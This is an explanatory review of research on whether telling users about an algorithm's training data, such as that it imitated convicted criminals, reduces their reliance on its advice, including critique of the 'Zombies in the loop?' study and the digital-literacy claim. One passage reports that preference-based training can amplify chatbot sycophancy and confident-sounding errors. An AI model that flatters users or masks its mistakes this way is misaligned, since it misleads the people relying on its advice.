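# Does Disclosing Training Data Protect People from Bad Algorithmic Advice? The Evidence, and the Role of Digital Literacy

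## How does training data bear on whether advice should be followed?

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning system learns the patterns it uses to give advice. Training-data disclosure means telling users about the source, composition, labellers or flaws of those examples. Many guidelines and laws assume that people who know what a system learned from will stop following it when its advice is poor. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl cast doubt on that assumption in *Zombies in the loop?* (2022), where people followed an algorithm's ethical advice even after reading that it imitated convicted criminals. They concluded that users need digital literacy, the general ability to use digital technology and judge what it produces, to benefit from such disclosure. Both claims are easier to assess after establishing how flaws in the examples affect the advice and how far people should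 follow flawed advice.

### From examples to advice

A university that wants to admit the students most likely to succeed can have an officer read each application and guess, or it can build a statistical model from the records of past students. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, built such a model using records from a master's programme in business administration. Each record paired eight facts about an applicant, such as undergraduate degree, test score and interview quality, with a measure of how well that person later did. Building the model means finding the weights for those facts that bring its forecasts as close as possible to the recorded results. The model then applies the same weights to a new applicant's facts to make a forecast. The language models behind chatbots have vastly more weights and are trained on text and people's ratings, but their weights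 also come from fitting examples.

A model is fitted only to its training examples, so misleading examples will produce misleading advice. Examples can mislead in several ways, which the business-school model can illustrate. The flaws described below are hypothetical, and Dietvorst and colleagues report none of them.

Suppose nearly all the past students had worked in banking. The weights would then suit bankers, and a forecast for a nurse would rest on a guess that the same weights suit nurses. Unrepresentative cases like these make forecasts less reliable for people in other jobs, but not for bankers.

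Training data can also contain wrong labels. A label is the recorded answer that the model learns to reproduce, here the student's later success, which was measured partly by promotions and raises in the two years after graduation. A graduate who founds a company gets no promotions. If the records count her as a failure, the model will learn to predict failure for applicants who resemble her. Random clerical errors do less harm to any one group, but they make predictions slightly worse for everyone.

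Labels can also come from biased judges. The school measured success partly by surveying students about how much they respected their classmates. If they respected women less for the same work, the model's weights would reflect that prejudice, even if every survey answer was recorded correctly. A model that copied the prejudice would still look accurate when tested on records held back from training, because the same students' opinions shaped those records.

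Something similar happens with chatbots, which developers train partly on people's ratings of competing answers. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), raters often prefer confident-sounding answers, whether or not they are correct, and this kind of training can amplify sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Chatbots learn to answer in the style raters prefer, which makes their errors harder to spot.

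A sensible user would respond differently to each flaw. If the training cases are unrepresentative, the user would distrust advice on the kinds of cases with few examples. If the data has a known bias, the user would adjust the advice in the opposite direction. If the labels contain random errors, the user would have less confidence in all the advice, but knowing about the errors would not help identify the bad recommendations. A user told only that the data "may contain errors or biases" cannot choose among these responses.

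### Over-reliance, under-reliance and how researchers measure them

Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, or that the user has good reason to distrust. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. All three describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, and the two differ often enough to matter. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they took its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Users saying they are more cautious after a disclosure is therefore weak evidence that they behave more cautiously.

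Where an answer is right or wrong, two shares describe the behaviour:

over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed / wrong recommendations received

under-reliance = right recommendations rejected / right recommendations received

Over-reliance and under-reliance are each of little use as a measure without the other. Someone who always follows a system's advice has an over-reliance of 100% and an under-reliance of zero, while someone who always ignores it tends to show the reverse. If researchers report only that over-reliance fell after a disclosure, readers can't tell whether users became more discerning or just started ignoring the advice. Yet when Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, they found over-reliance reported in 13 and under-reliance in eight.

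Another weakness of the two shares is that agreement can be coincidental. A user who would have made the same mistake alone counts as having followed wrong advice. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments had participants answer both before and after seeing the advice. Researchers can then look only at cases where the person and the system first disagreed, and measure how often people who started out wrong switched to right advice and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. Ten of the experiments did this. Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on the measures, so two studies that both report "over-reliance" may have divided by different totals.

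For numerical judgments the standard measure is the weight of advice, which Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give as:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who first guesses 200, receives the advice 240 and settles on 212 has moved 12 of the 40 units towards the advice, a weight of 0.3. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0 and adopting it gives 1. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that experiments typically find a mean weight of about 0.3, but notes that the mean can mislead. Thirty people who adopt the advice and seventy who ignore it also average 0.3. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero, and it has no clear meaning when someone moves away from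 the advice or overshoots it. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* excluded a few per cent of its trials for these reasons.

Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people still moved 32% of the way towards advice when the description of the adviser suggested it would be poor. They moved 37% with a neutral description and 48% with a favourable one. People do respond to what they learn about a source, but an unfavourable description reduced the shift by only five percentage points compared with a neutral one. These descriptions covered things like whether the adviser was a novice or an expert, so a notice about training data might work better or worse.

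Moral and personal questions are harder to assess because there may be no agreed answer against which to count errors. Researchers can still calculate the weight of advice, but it doesn't show whether people were right to revise their answers. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, for example, participants rated how trustworthy a face looked on a scale of 0 to 100, saw other people's average rating and could then revise their own.

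Another option is to give different people opposite advice on the same question and compare their answers:

influence of advice = average judgment of people advised one way − average judgment of people advised the other way

Researchers can measure an algorithm's influence by comparing people it advised to act with people it advised against acting. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second think acting is right, the influence is 30 percentage points. To test a disclosure, researchers measure the influence with and without it, which doesn't require deciding whether acting is right. If people have good reason to disregard a source, its influence should shrink towards zero once they learn the reason. However, the measure describes groups, and it cannot show which individuals the advice swayed or whether it swayed them for the worse.

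### Why disclosure should help, and where it can fail

Disclosing training data protects users only if they notice the information, understand it, infer from it how good the particular piece of advice is, and change their decision accordingly. Modest losses at each step add up. In a hypothetical case where 80% of the users who reach each step complete it, only 41% would complete all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

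Whether users notice a disclosure about training data depends as much on where it appears as on the users themselves. A developer can satisfy a documentation rule by putting the information in a technical document filed with a regulator, but the person looking at a recommendation may never see it. To understand the disclosure, users need to know at least that the system reproduces patterns in its examples. Someone who pictures a computer working out the correct answer has no reason to care whose cases it learned from. Digital literacy might make a difference mostly by giving users this understanding.

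Inference requires more of the user, who has to get from a fact about thousands of past cases to a judgment about the current one. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, point out that people need cues that vary from case to case, because a constant cue gives no basis for accepting one recommendation and overriding the next. Most notices about training data are the same for every case, so the user has to work out whether the flaw affects this one.

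Their own experiment shows how the inference can go wrong even with a cue that does vary. 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from a system that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers arranged the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants who could see them agree followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing them disagree had no effect. The result is a warning that disclosure in general can make advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to find. It doesn't test training-data disclosure, because participants saw how the system assessed each car and not what it was trained on.

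Even a user who draws the correct inference may not act on it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system. In an experiment with 1,572 people, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) found that AI advice could lead participants to break ethical rules for profit, even when they knew an AI system had produced it. It was as corrupting as advice from humans. The experiment shows that knowing the source of advice can leave behaviour unchanged. However, knowing that an AI system learned from bad examples is a much stronger reason to distrust its advice than knowing that an AI system wrote it, so the experiment does not settle whether that stronger information would have more effect.

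### Why the distrust has to be selective

An invented example shows what a successful disclosure would have to achieve. A system advises a loan officer on whether applicants will repay. Its training data covers 10,000 past applicants, 9,500 salaried and 500 self-employed. Its advice is right 90% of the time for salaried applicants and 60% of the time for self-employed ones. The officer, working alone, is right 75% of the time for both groups. The last column of the table assumes that new applicants are also 95% salaried and 5% self-employed.

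| What the officer does | Right on salaried | Right on self-employed | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all advice | 90% | 60% | 88.5% |
| Follows advice on salaried applicants only | 90% | 75% | 89.25% |
| Ignores all advice | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Someone who ignores the system only for self-employed applicants gains 15 points of accuracy on those applications and loses none on the rest. Someone who ignores it for everyone gains the same 15 points on the self-employed but loses 15 points on the salaried, who are 95% of the applicants, so overall accuracy drops by 13.5 points. Always ignoring the system would be more accurate than always following it only if more than half the applicants were self-employed.

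In the overall column, selective distrust raises accuracy by only three-quarters of a point. A bank that tracked only this total would hardly notice the flaw, although a self-employed applicant would notice the difference.

A disclosure may leave out facts that would help the officer in this example. "500 of our 10,000 examples were self-employed" describes the composition of the training data, but it doesn't give the system's 60% accuracy on those borrowers. Five hundred examples might have been enough if self-employed borrowers followed simple patterns. The officer also needs a fair idea of her own accuracy. If she were right only 55% of the time on the self-employed, she should follow the system there too. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, makes the general point that whether reliance is appropriate depends on how accurate the person and the machine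 are relative to each other.

Sensible behaviour will still produce some errors. The system's prediction is correct for 60 of every 100 self-employed applicants. An officer who rightly decides these cases alone will contradict it on about 15 of those 60, if her mistakes are unrelated to its mistakes, which gives an under-reliance rate of 25%. No available policy in the table would have done better for these applicants, but a raw error count doesn't show that. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead compares people's results with what they could have achieved by using the human's predictions alone, the system's alone, or the best possible combination of the two.

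*Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations* (2021) proposes that designers lower users' trust in AI across the board, on the grounds that systems that learn from noisy records of human behaviour are bound to produce uncertain and incorrect results. That would be good policy for a system that does worse than its users on most cases, but bad policy for the loan adviser. Older research on statistical forecasting suggests that the loan adviser is not unusual. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

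People also bring existing attitudes about algorithms to a disclosure. Dietvorst and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it forecasts better than a person. In five studies, participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a human make forecasts, both or neither, and then chose which one's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm perform, and therefore sometimes err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

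Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency. Their participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The weight of advice was 0.45 among those who believed the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who believed it came from people. The two findings conflict less than their names suggest because, as Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the earlier studies who had not seen the algorithm err mostly chose it too. Appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among national security professionals, who gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

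A notice about training data often reaches people who have not yet seen the system make a mistake, the condition in which Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation. The notice has to reduce their reliance on the system, as seeing errors did in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, but only where the training data make its advice unreliable. Dietvorst's participants turned against the algorithm as a whole. If a notice moved the loan officer from appreciation to aversion in the same way, it would spare the self-employed a 15-point loss but impose an equal loss on everyone else.

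## Do people disregard an algorithm's advice once told it was trained on convicted criminals?

A notice about bad training data protects people only if it makes the advice less influential. *Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022) tested a very damaging notice by telling participants that the algorithm giving them moral advice imitated convicted criminals. Its advice still shifted their judgments by 17.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.6 points for the same advice from a human convict. That contrast mostly holds up under scrutiny. It is less clear whether the notice reduced the algorithm's influence, because the study compared each algorithm with human advisers but not with the other algorithms.

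### A friend, a stranger and an adviser

Participants imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger. In the business version, they were recruiters with two candidates left, and they thought the stranger was more suitable but felt obliged to the friend. In the health version, they were choosing who got the next place on a waiting list for donated kidneys. In the law version, they were prosecutors pursuing money laundering who had to raid either the friend's firm or the stranger's, both of which were suspicious.

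Each participant saw one version and received one recommendation, which the software picked at random. The adviser called favouring the friend either ethically acceptable or unacceptable, and gave no reasons. Participants then used a slider to show how far they agreed that they would decide for the stranger, from 0 ("fully disagree") to 100 ("fully agree").

Participants also read that nobody would ever learn whether they had followed the advice. This was meant to make them feel advised rather than supervised. It also makes the results easier to interpret, since participants who followed the advice weren't doing so to please an employer.

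Only the description of the adviser varied between groups:

- **Impartial human:** the advice came from an impartial human adviser.
- **Impartial algorithm:** the advice came from an AI-powered algorithm that imitated decisions resting on the moral judgments of impartial human advisers.
- **Opaque algorithm:** nobody knew what the algorithm based its advice on.
- **Human convict:** the advice came from a convicted criminal.
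- **Convict-trained algorithm:** the algorithm imitated decisions resting on the moral judgments of convicted criminals.

Study 1 tested the impartial human and impartial algorithm conditions, Study 2 the opaque algorithm, and Study 3 the two convict conditions. The researchers ran all three in March 2021 on CloudResearch, an online platform for finding study participants. They recruited 2,017 US residents and paid each $1.25 for about five minutes' work. They had preregistered the studies by publicly recording the conditions, main measures and planned analyses in advance. As planned, they dropped everyone who failed a comprehension question, which left 1,593 people.

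### What the advice changed

In the table below, the shift is each adviser's influence in points on the scale, and a more negative number means more influence. The standard error is how much the estimate would typically vary by chance between samples. For the last two columns, Krügel and colleagues turned scores into decisions by counting anyone below 50 as favouring the friend.

| Adviser | People | Shift in score (standard error) | Favoured friend when advised against | Favoured friend when advised it was acceptable |
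|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 310 | −16.03 (3.75) | 23% | 43% |
| Impartial algorithm | 323 | −12.75 (3.52) | 20% | 34% |
| Opaque algorithm | 309 | −11.01 (3.56) | 21% | 32% |
| Convict-trained algorithm | 321 | −17.52 (3.29) | 15% | 36% |
| Human convict | 330 | −1.59 (3.64) | 28% | 27% |

All three algorithms had a statistically significant effect on people's scores. Their effects on decisions followed the same pattern, although the opaque algorithm's 11-point effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058).

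People ignored the advice when it came from a human convict, which shows that they were reading the description of the adviser and could discount advice because of it. This group matters most for interpreting the other results. Without it, a critic could argue that people move towards any recommendation on the screen, whoever makes it, and that the effect isn't specific to algorithms.

People also followed the convict-trained algorithm in both directions, at least as readily when it said favouring a friend was acceptable as when it advised against it. Compared with people who got the same recommendation from the human convict, those advised by the algorithm scored about 9 points lower in the first case and about 7 points higher in the second. If participants had reasoned that "even criminals think this is wrong", which would be a sensible reason to heed a convict's advice against favouring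 a friend, only that advice should have worked.

"Zombies" is still a strong word for these participants. When the convict-trained algorithm advised them that favouring the friend was acceptable, 64% chose the stranger anyway. Krügel and colleagues acknowledge that people did not follow any adviser slavishly. The advisers' influence also varied between versions of the dilemma. The impartial human and impartial algorithm had less effect on recruiters than on prosecutors and health officials, while the opaque algorithm had little effect on the health officials. With only about 100 people per version for each adviser, much of that variation could be chance.

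The researchers argue that having a "human in the loop", a person who makes or approves the final decision after receiving an algorithm's output, offers little protection if that person trusts the algorithm too readily. Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) go further in *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, a set of seminar slides, writing that "it's mostly AI that makes the decision". Their own data don't support that. Switching the convict-trained algorithm's recommendation changed the share favouring the friend by 21 percentage points. That is a worrying influence for such a source, but most people would probably have made the same choice either way.

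After deciding, between 21% and 26% of participants agreed that they would have made a different judgment without the advice, and between 51% and 60% agreed that this was true of most other participants. The answers hardly differed between human and algorithmic advisers. Krügel and colleagues see "considerable potential for self-deception", since so few people admitted to being influenced by advice that clearly moved the averages.

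The figures support only part of that reading. The two sets of answers do conflict, because if only a quarter of people were influenced, those who thought most others were influenced were wrong. But the figure of a quarter may have been about right. If nobody reacted against the advice by doing the opposite, then 21 in every 100 people would have decided differently had the convict-trained algorithm made the opposite recommendation, and at most 21 would have done so with no advice at all. Many others may have moved a few points along the scale without noticing, but the experiment can't identify them because each person gave only one score.

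### Did the notice reduce the algorithm's influence at all?

Krügel and colleagues conclude that "users care little about how trustworthy the algorithm is", because none of the three algorithms differed significantly in influence from the impartial human. But these comparisons are too imprecise to rule out a difference. They estimate that the opaque algorithm had 5.07 points less influence than the impartial human, with a standard error of 5.17. A 95% interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, extends from 15 points less influence to 5 points more, which is wide given that the human's whole influence was only 16 points.

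A human benchmark also answers a different question from the one a regulator would ask. A regulator wants to know whether people who learn about bad training data follow the algorithm less than they otherwise would. The nearest comparison in these data is between the convict-trained and impartial algorithms, and the article does not report it. Treating the two samples as independent, the published figures give a rough answer:

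difference in influence = 17.52 − 12.75 = 4.77 points

standard error = √(3.29² + 3.52²) = 4.82 points

95% interval = 4.77 ± 1.96 × 4.82, or about −4.7 to 14.2 points

The best estimate is that the convict-trained algorithm had slightly more influence than the impartial one, whereas an effective notice should have reduced its influence. The interval includes a reduction of up to 4.7 points, so the results are compatible with a notice that cut the algorithm's influence by a fifth but hard to reconcile with one that halved it. They rule out a notice that removed the influence altogether, because the interval for the convict-trained algorithm's own influence runs from 11 to 24 points. In the decisions, its effect on the share favouring the friend was also larger than the impartial algorithm's, by 7 percentage points, with an interval of about −6 to 20.

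The samples were too small to detect a modest benefit. They gave an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two algorithms only if the true difference was at least about 13.5 points, which is more than the impartial algorithm's entire influence of 12.75 points. Earlier research suggests that any benefit would be modest. In the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled, an unfavourable description reduced the weight of advice by only about a seventh, which here would be less than two points.

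In the same calculation for human advisers, calling the adviser a convict instead of an impartial adviser reduced the influence of the advice by 14.4 points (interval about 4 to 25). So the label made people rely less on a person's advice, but apparently not on an algorithm's. The two effects differ by 19.2 points (interval about 5 to 33). This estimate is imprecise, but its interval excludes zero, and it is the best support in the data for the paper's central finding that people mostly did not extend their distrust of convicts to an algorithm that copied convicts.

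All these comparisons are between studies, and people were not randomly assigned to them. The studies ran on the same platform in the same month, with the same dilemmas and wording, and no one could take part twice. But differences between the groups who signed up could still distort the results.

Study 3 shows that this is a real possibility. It tested the convict-trained algorithm first and the human convict afterwards, so even the comparison within that study is not fully randomised. Men made up 60% and 67% of the two groups with the human convict, against 46% and 35% of those with the convict-trained algorithm. Men in this study leaned towards the friend by nearly 7 points more than women did.

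Krügel and colleagues reran their analysis with controls for sex, age, moral outlook and attitudes to AI. The gap between the algorithm's influence and the human convict's fell only from 15.9 to 14.2 points and remained statistically significant. The controls account for men being generally kinder to their friends, but not for the possibility that men respond less to advice from anyone, which would make the human convict look less influential than he was. The published analysis doesn't let the effect of advice differ between men and women, though such a difference would have to be very large to explain a 14-point gap.

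Within each run, people were randomly assigned a recommendation, so each shift in the table is a randomised estimate. The finding that people followed the convict-trained algorithm does not depend on a comparison with any other group.

### Was it a mistake to follow the advice?

The experiment is evidence of over-reliance only if people had good reason to disregard the algorithm. Its designers needed a source whose moral advice almost everyone would discount, and they saw two problems with choosing convicts. First, a conviction indicates bad character only if the law is just and the court convicted the right person. Second, criminals may know what is right and do wrong anyway, so they could still give good moral advice.

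In reply, Krügel and colleagues cite psychological research in which offenders' moral judgment differs from other people's. This research is clearer for juveniles than for adults, for whom they call the evidence "more mixed". Some of it concerns psychopaths, who are not typical of people with a criminal record. Someone convicted of fraud may be a bad judge of whether to give a job to a friend, but it is hard to see why someone convicted of possessing cannabis would be.

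Their better reply is the condition in which the advice came from a human convict. Their argument requires only that participants regard convicts as bad moral judges, whether or not they are, and participants ignored the convict's advice. Discrimination against former offenders in jobs and housing suggests that this distrust is common outside the experiment too. Anyone who dismisses a convict's moral judgment but follows a machine that copies convicts' moral judgments needs to justify the difference.

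One possible explanation is that the notice described an algorithm that imitated multiple convicted criminals, while the human adviser was a single convict. Combining many people's judgments can cancel out individual grudges and eccentricities, but not a bias they share. The notice was meant to make participants suspect a shared bias, but a participant who thought convicts were more erratic than biased could reasonably have trusted the algorithm more. A condition in which a panel of human convicts gave the advice would have tested this.

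It is also hard to say that anyone who followed the algorithm chose wrongly, since the dilemma has no agreed answer. The researchers lean towards treating the stranger as the better choice. In *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, the abstract of a talk on the experiments, Krügel describes the choice as one between a more and a less ethical alternative. The article offers some support for this view, since participants leaned more towards the stranger the more moral they considered themselves compared with others. On average, though, they rated themselves 68 on a scale where 50 meant as moral as everyone else, and such flattering self-assessments are weak evidence of what is right.

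If favouring the stranger is more ethical, as the authors believe, half of the convict-trained algorithm's recommendations were good. Among the people it advised against favouring the friend, only 15% favoured the friend, the lowest share in any group. On this view, those who took that advice followed a disreputable source to the better decision, and the algorithm's influence was harmful only for those it steered towards the friend.

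The experiment by Krügel and colleagues also had no group that decided without advice, so it can't show how many people the advice led astray. The experiment by Leib and colleagues on dishonesty for profit had such a group, and Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, computationally reproduced its main results. Advice promoting dishonesty increased dishonest behaviour by about 15% compared with no advice, while advice promoting honesty had no significant effect. With a similar baseline, Krügel and colleagues could have shown whether their algorithms' advice mainly corrupted people or mainly improved them.

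The choices in *Zombies in the Loop?* were also hypothetical, with no real job, kidney or friend at stake. Participants may have followed the advice to finish a five-minute task quickly, in which case the experiment exaggerates how much an algorithm would influence a real recruiter. Or they may have found it easy to act on principle because the friend was imaginary, in which case a real recruiter would be easier to sway towards a friend. The paper doesn't list this among its limitations, which are that it used only one kind of dilemma and only algorithms that learn from examples. Its authors believe the findings generalise but say that others should test them on further dilemmas.

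Another difficulty is that participants answered the comprehension question after they had seen the advice and made their decision. About a fifth failed it (23% in Study 1, 22% in Study 2 and 18% in Study 3). Excluding them can make the randomised groups less comparable, because a description that confused more people would lose more of them. The researchers had committed to the exclusions beforehand, so they could not have chosen them to improve the results, but this does not prevent uneven losses between groups.

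Excluding inattentive participants probably makes the disclosure look more effective than it would be in ordinary use. They are the least likely to absorb a notice, and a real recruitment system would have to protect them too. The participants who remained had paid some attention, and the notice was hard to miss because it was on the same screen as the decision.

Participants who passed the question may still not have taken in the part about convicts. The article describes the question as a probe of "understanding and attention", and all participants saw the same screen, whichever adviser they had read about. They were not asked later what the algorithm had learned from or how credible they found its training data. The article therefore can't separate participants who understood the notice and followed the algorithm anyway from those who read "algorithm" and skimmed the rest. The near-zero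 influence of the human convict suggests that most people read that description carefully, but "a convicted criminal" is much easier to absorb than a sentence about an algorithm modelled on convicted criminals' judgments. The distinction matters for disclosure because better wording might be enough for people who skimmed, while people who understood would need some reason to connect the data with the advice.

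### What later studies have replicated

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the convict-trained condition, with a language model or any other system. The finding that people follow an algorithm said to imitate criminals therefore rests on 321 people who faced one type of dilemma in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Most of them had probably never talked with an AI system that gave moral advice. People who now consult chatbots may have firmer ideas about what such systems can do, but it is unknown whether that would make the notice more or less effective.

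*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) replicated the less surprising result of Study 1 in four studies, finding that moral advice from an AI system influences people about as much as advice from a human. The advice came with explanations, unlike the bare verdicts in *Zombies in the Loop?*, and the dilemmas ranged from sacrificing one person to save others to everyday conflicts between selfishness and altruism.

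One of Wolff's studies also addresses a weakness of the 2022 design by having people decide before they saw any advice. Many changed their decision when the advice opposed it, and an AI adviser was about as likely as a human one to change their minds. These changes are better evidence that advice influences individuals than a difference between group averages would be. But Wolff varied the dilemmas, the advisers and the timing of the advice, not what people learned about the AI system's training data. The studies make it more credible that people take moral advice from machines, but they don't show whether people would stop if they knew the machine had been trained on a bad source.

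The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four preregistered studies, with more than 2,600 participants, in which people trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones even when both gave the same advice. The gap depended partly on the advice, and people were especially wary of AI advisers that reasoned in a utilitarian way, accepting harm to some people for a greater overall benefit. These findings and those of Wolff and Krügel and colleagues, who measured people's decisions rather than their trust, can both be true because people's stated trust in an adviser often differs from what they do with its advice.

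Language models have also made it harder to assume that people are wrong to be influenced by an algorithm's advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's answers with those of the New York Times's ethics columnist. The 187 participants, who included members of the public, business students and a panel of scholars and clergy, rated the two as about equally useful. When asked to choose between them, 57% preferred GPT-4's advice. Ratings of usefulness don't prove that advice is good, but taking moral advice from GPT-4 isn't obviously foolish. A replication with a language model would need to give people a specific reason to distrust it, as the notice about convicted criminals did, and check whether their decisions changed.

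### The claim about digital literacy

The abstract of the first preprint of *Zombies in the Loop?*, posted on 30 June 2021, said that users "need digital literacy to benefit from transparency". When Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2021) revised the preprint that November, the abstract instead suggested literacy as "a potential remedy". The published abstract keeps this more cautious wording.

The stronger claim remains in the body of the article. After reporting Study 3, the article says that "it seems" that "digital literacy is needed" for users to benefit from transparency. Its conclusion is firmer: "we need to improve digital literacy". In the 2023 slides, Ostermaier and colleagues called transparency necessary but not sufficient and wrote that responsible use "ultimately takes digital literacy". Readers of the full article would therefore think the experiments had shown that digital literacy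 is required, which the published abstract only suggests.

The experiments could not have supported a conclusion about digital literacy, because Krügel and colleagues did not test what participants knew about algorithms or give any group lessons in digital literacy. They asked how excited participants were about AI, how much they feared it and how willing they were to interact with it, but someone can be excited about AI without knowing that it learns from examples. These attitudes also had no noticeable effect on whether participants leaned towards the friend or the stranger.

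The argument for digital literacy is inferred from the failure of the notice. Participants had the relevant information but did not use it, and the paper proposes that they lacked the ability to see what it meant. That is plausible, but the same result would occur if people understood that the algorithm would reproduce convicts' judgments and wanted an excuse to stop agonising over a dilemma. The paper raises a version of that possibility when discussing the opaque algorithm, and teaching people how algorithms learn would do little about it.

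They also mention another remedy, letting users discover through trial and error that AI makes mistakes, but write that "we feel it is better to improve digital literacy" and cite a review of research on algorithm aversion by Burton, Stein and Jensen. Earlier in the article, they cite the same review and a study by Dietvorst and colleagues for the idea that digital literacy can reduce aversion to algorithms, making people more willing to take an algorithm's advice. Digital literacy could conceivably give people more confidence in good algorithms and less in bad ones, but their recommendation depends on the second effect and the work they cite is about the first.

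In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel and colleagues later concluded that protecting users from chatbots' moral advice may take ethical literacy as well as digital literacy. This makes it harder to argue that digital literacy is enough, since people who know how algorithms work might be just as eager for someone else to resolve their dilemmas.

A proper test of the literacy claim would combine the convict notice with a measure of what participants know about AI, or with a lesson given to a random subset of them. If the claim is right, the notice should reduce the algorithm's influence more among those who know more. Such a test would need far more participants than the 2022 experiments had. Those experiments were too small to measure even a moderate effect of the notice across all participants, and comparing its effect between two groups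 requires a larger sample still.

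## Why would people follow advice they have reason to distrust?

Whether digital literacy would help depends on why people followed the convict-trained algorithm. There are four main explanations, which predict different things.

| Explanation | Why people follow the advice | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A way out | Advice relieves them of a hard choice | The source and the reasons matter little, and advice has most influence on hard questions |
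| Assumed competence | They presume a system is good at its job unless something shows otherwise | People follow an unexplained system, but a damaging enough disclosure stops them |
| Machine heuristic | They apply a rule of thumb that machines are objective and accurate | A bad source discredits a person but not a machine |
| Unnoticed influence | They don't think the advice affects them, so they don't resist it | People misjudge what they would have decided alone |

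More than one of these explanations could be true. In most of the relevant experiments, participants were told that their adviser was an AI system, not that it had learned from a bad source, so the results are only indirect evidence about training-data disclosure.

### Do people take advice to escape a hard choice?

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others. The researchers then showed each of 1,851 people one of these answers and one of two dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large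 stranger off a bridge into its path.

Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". Others read that the same answer came from a moral adviser. The follow-up experiment in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* used only the bridge dilemma and removed the reasons from some of the answers. The table shows the bridge results from both experiments, with the influence of the advice in percentage points in the last column.

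| Experiment | Adviser | Reasons given? | Thought pushing was right when advised to push | Thought so when advised not to | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Moral adviser | Yes | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| December 2022 | ChatGPT | Yes | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| May 2023 | Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| May 2023 | Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |
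| May 2023 | ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |

Removing the reasons from ChatGPT's advice did not weaken its influence. The bare recommendations had 11 points more influence than the reasoned ones, though a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval of about −2 to 24. People noticed the reasons, since they rated the reasoned advice as more plausible (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they didn't follow it more often. The researchers conclude that people want "cheap ways out of moral dilemmas" and will take any advice they get.

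That can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the 2022 experiments ignored the human convict, whose advice offered just as easy a way out. People evidently hold advisers to some minimum standard, which the convict-trained algorithm met but the convict did not.

The trolley results also fit this explanation poorly. Krügel and colleagues describe the switch dilemma as the more ambiguous of the two, yet advice influenced participants' answers more in the bridge dilemma. The explanation could still hold, because pushing a man to his death may be more distressing to think about, but neither paper reports how hard participants found the choice.

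People may follow advice they distrust because it spares them the distress of deciding for themselves. The best evidence for this comes from *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024). Across two studies with 1,925 participants, people with more "fear of invalidity", a dread of making the wrong decision, were more easily swayed by both ChatGPT and experts. Their trust in AI did not explain this. People who dread being wrong have the most to gain from letting someone else decide. However, advice had less effect on decisions based on negative emotions, which is odd if people take advice to escape distress.

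Some people may follow the advice to save effort. Wolff concludes that people adopt AI advice as a shortcut, but also found that they were more likely to revise a decision when they thought the advice was helpful. This suggests they judged the advice to some extent, unless they called it helpful because they had followed it.

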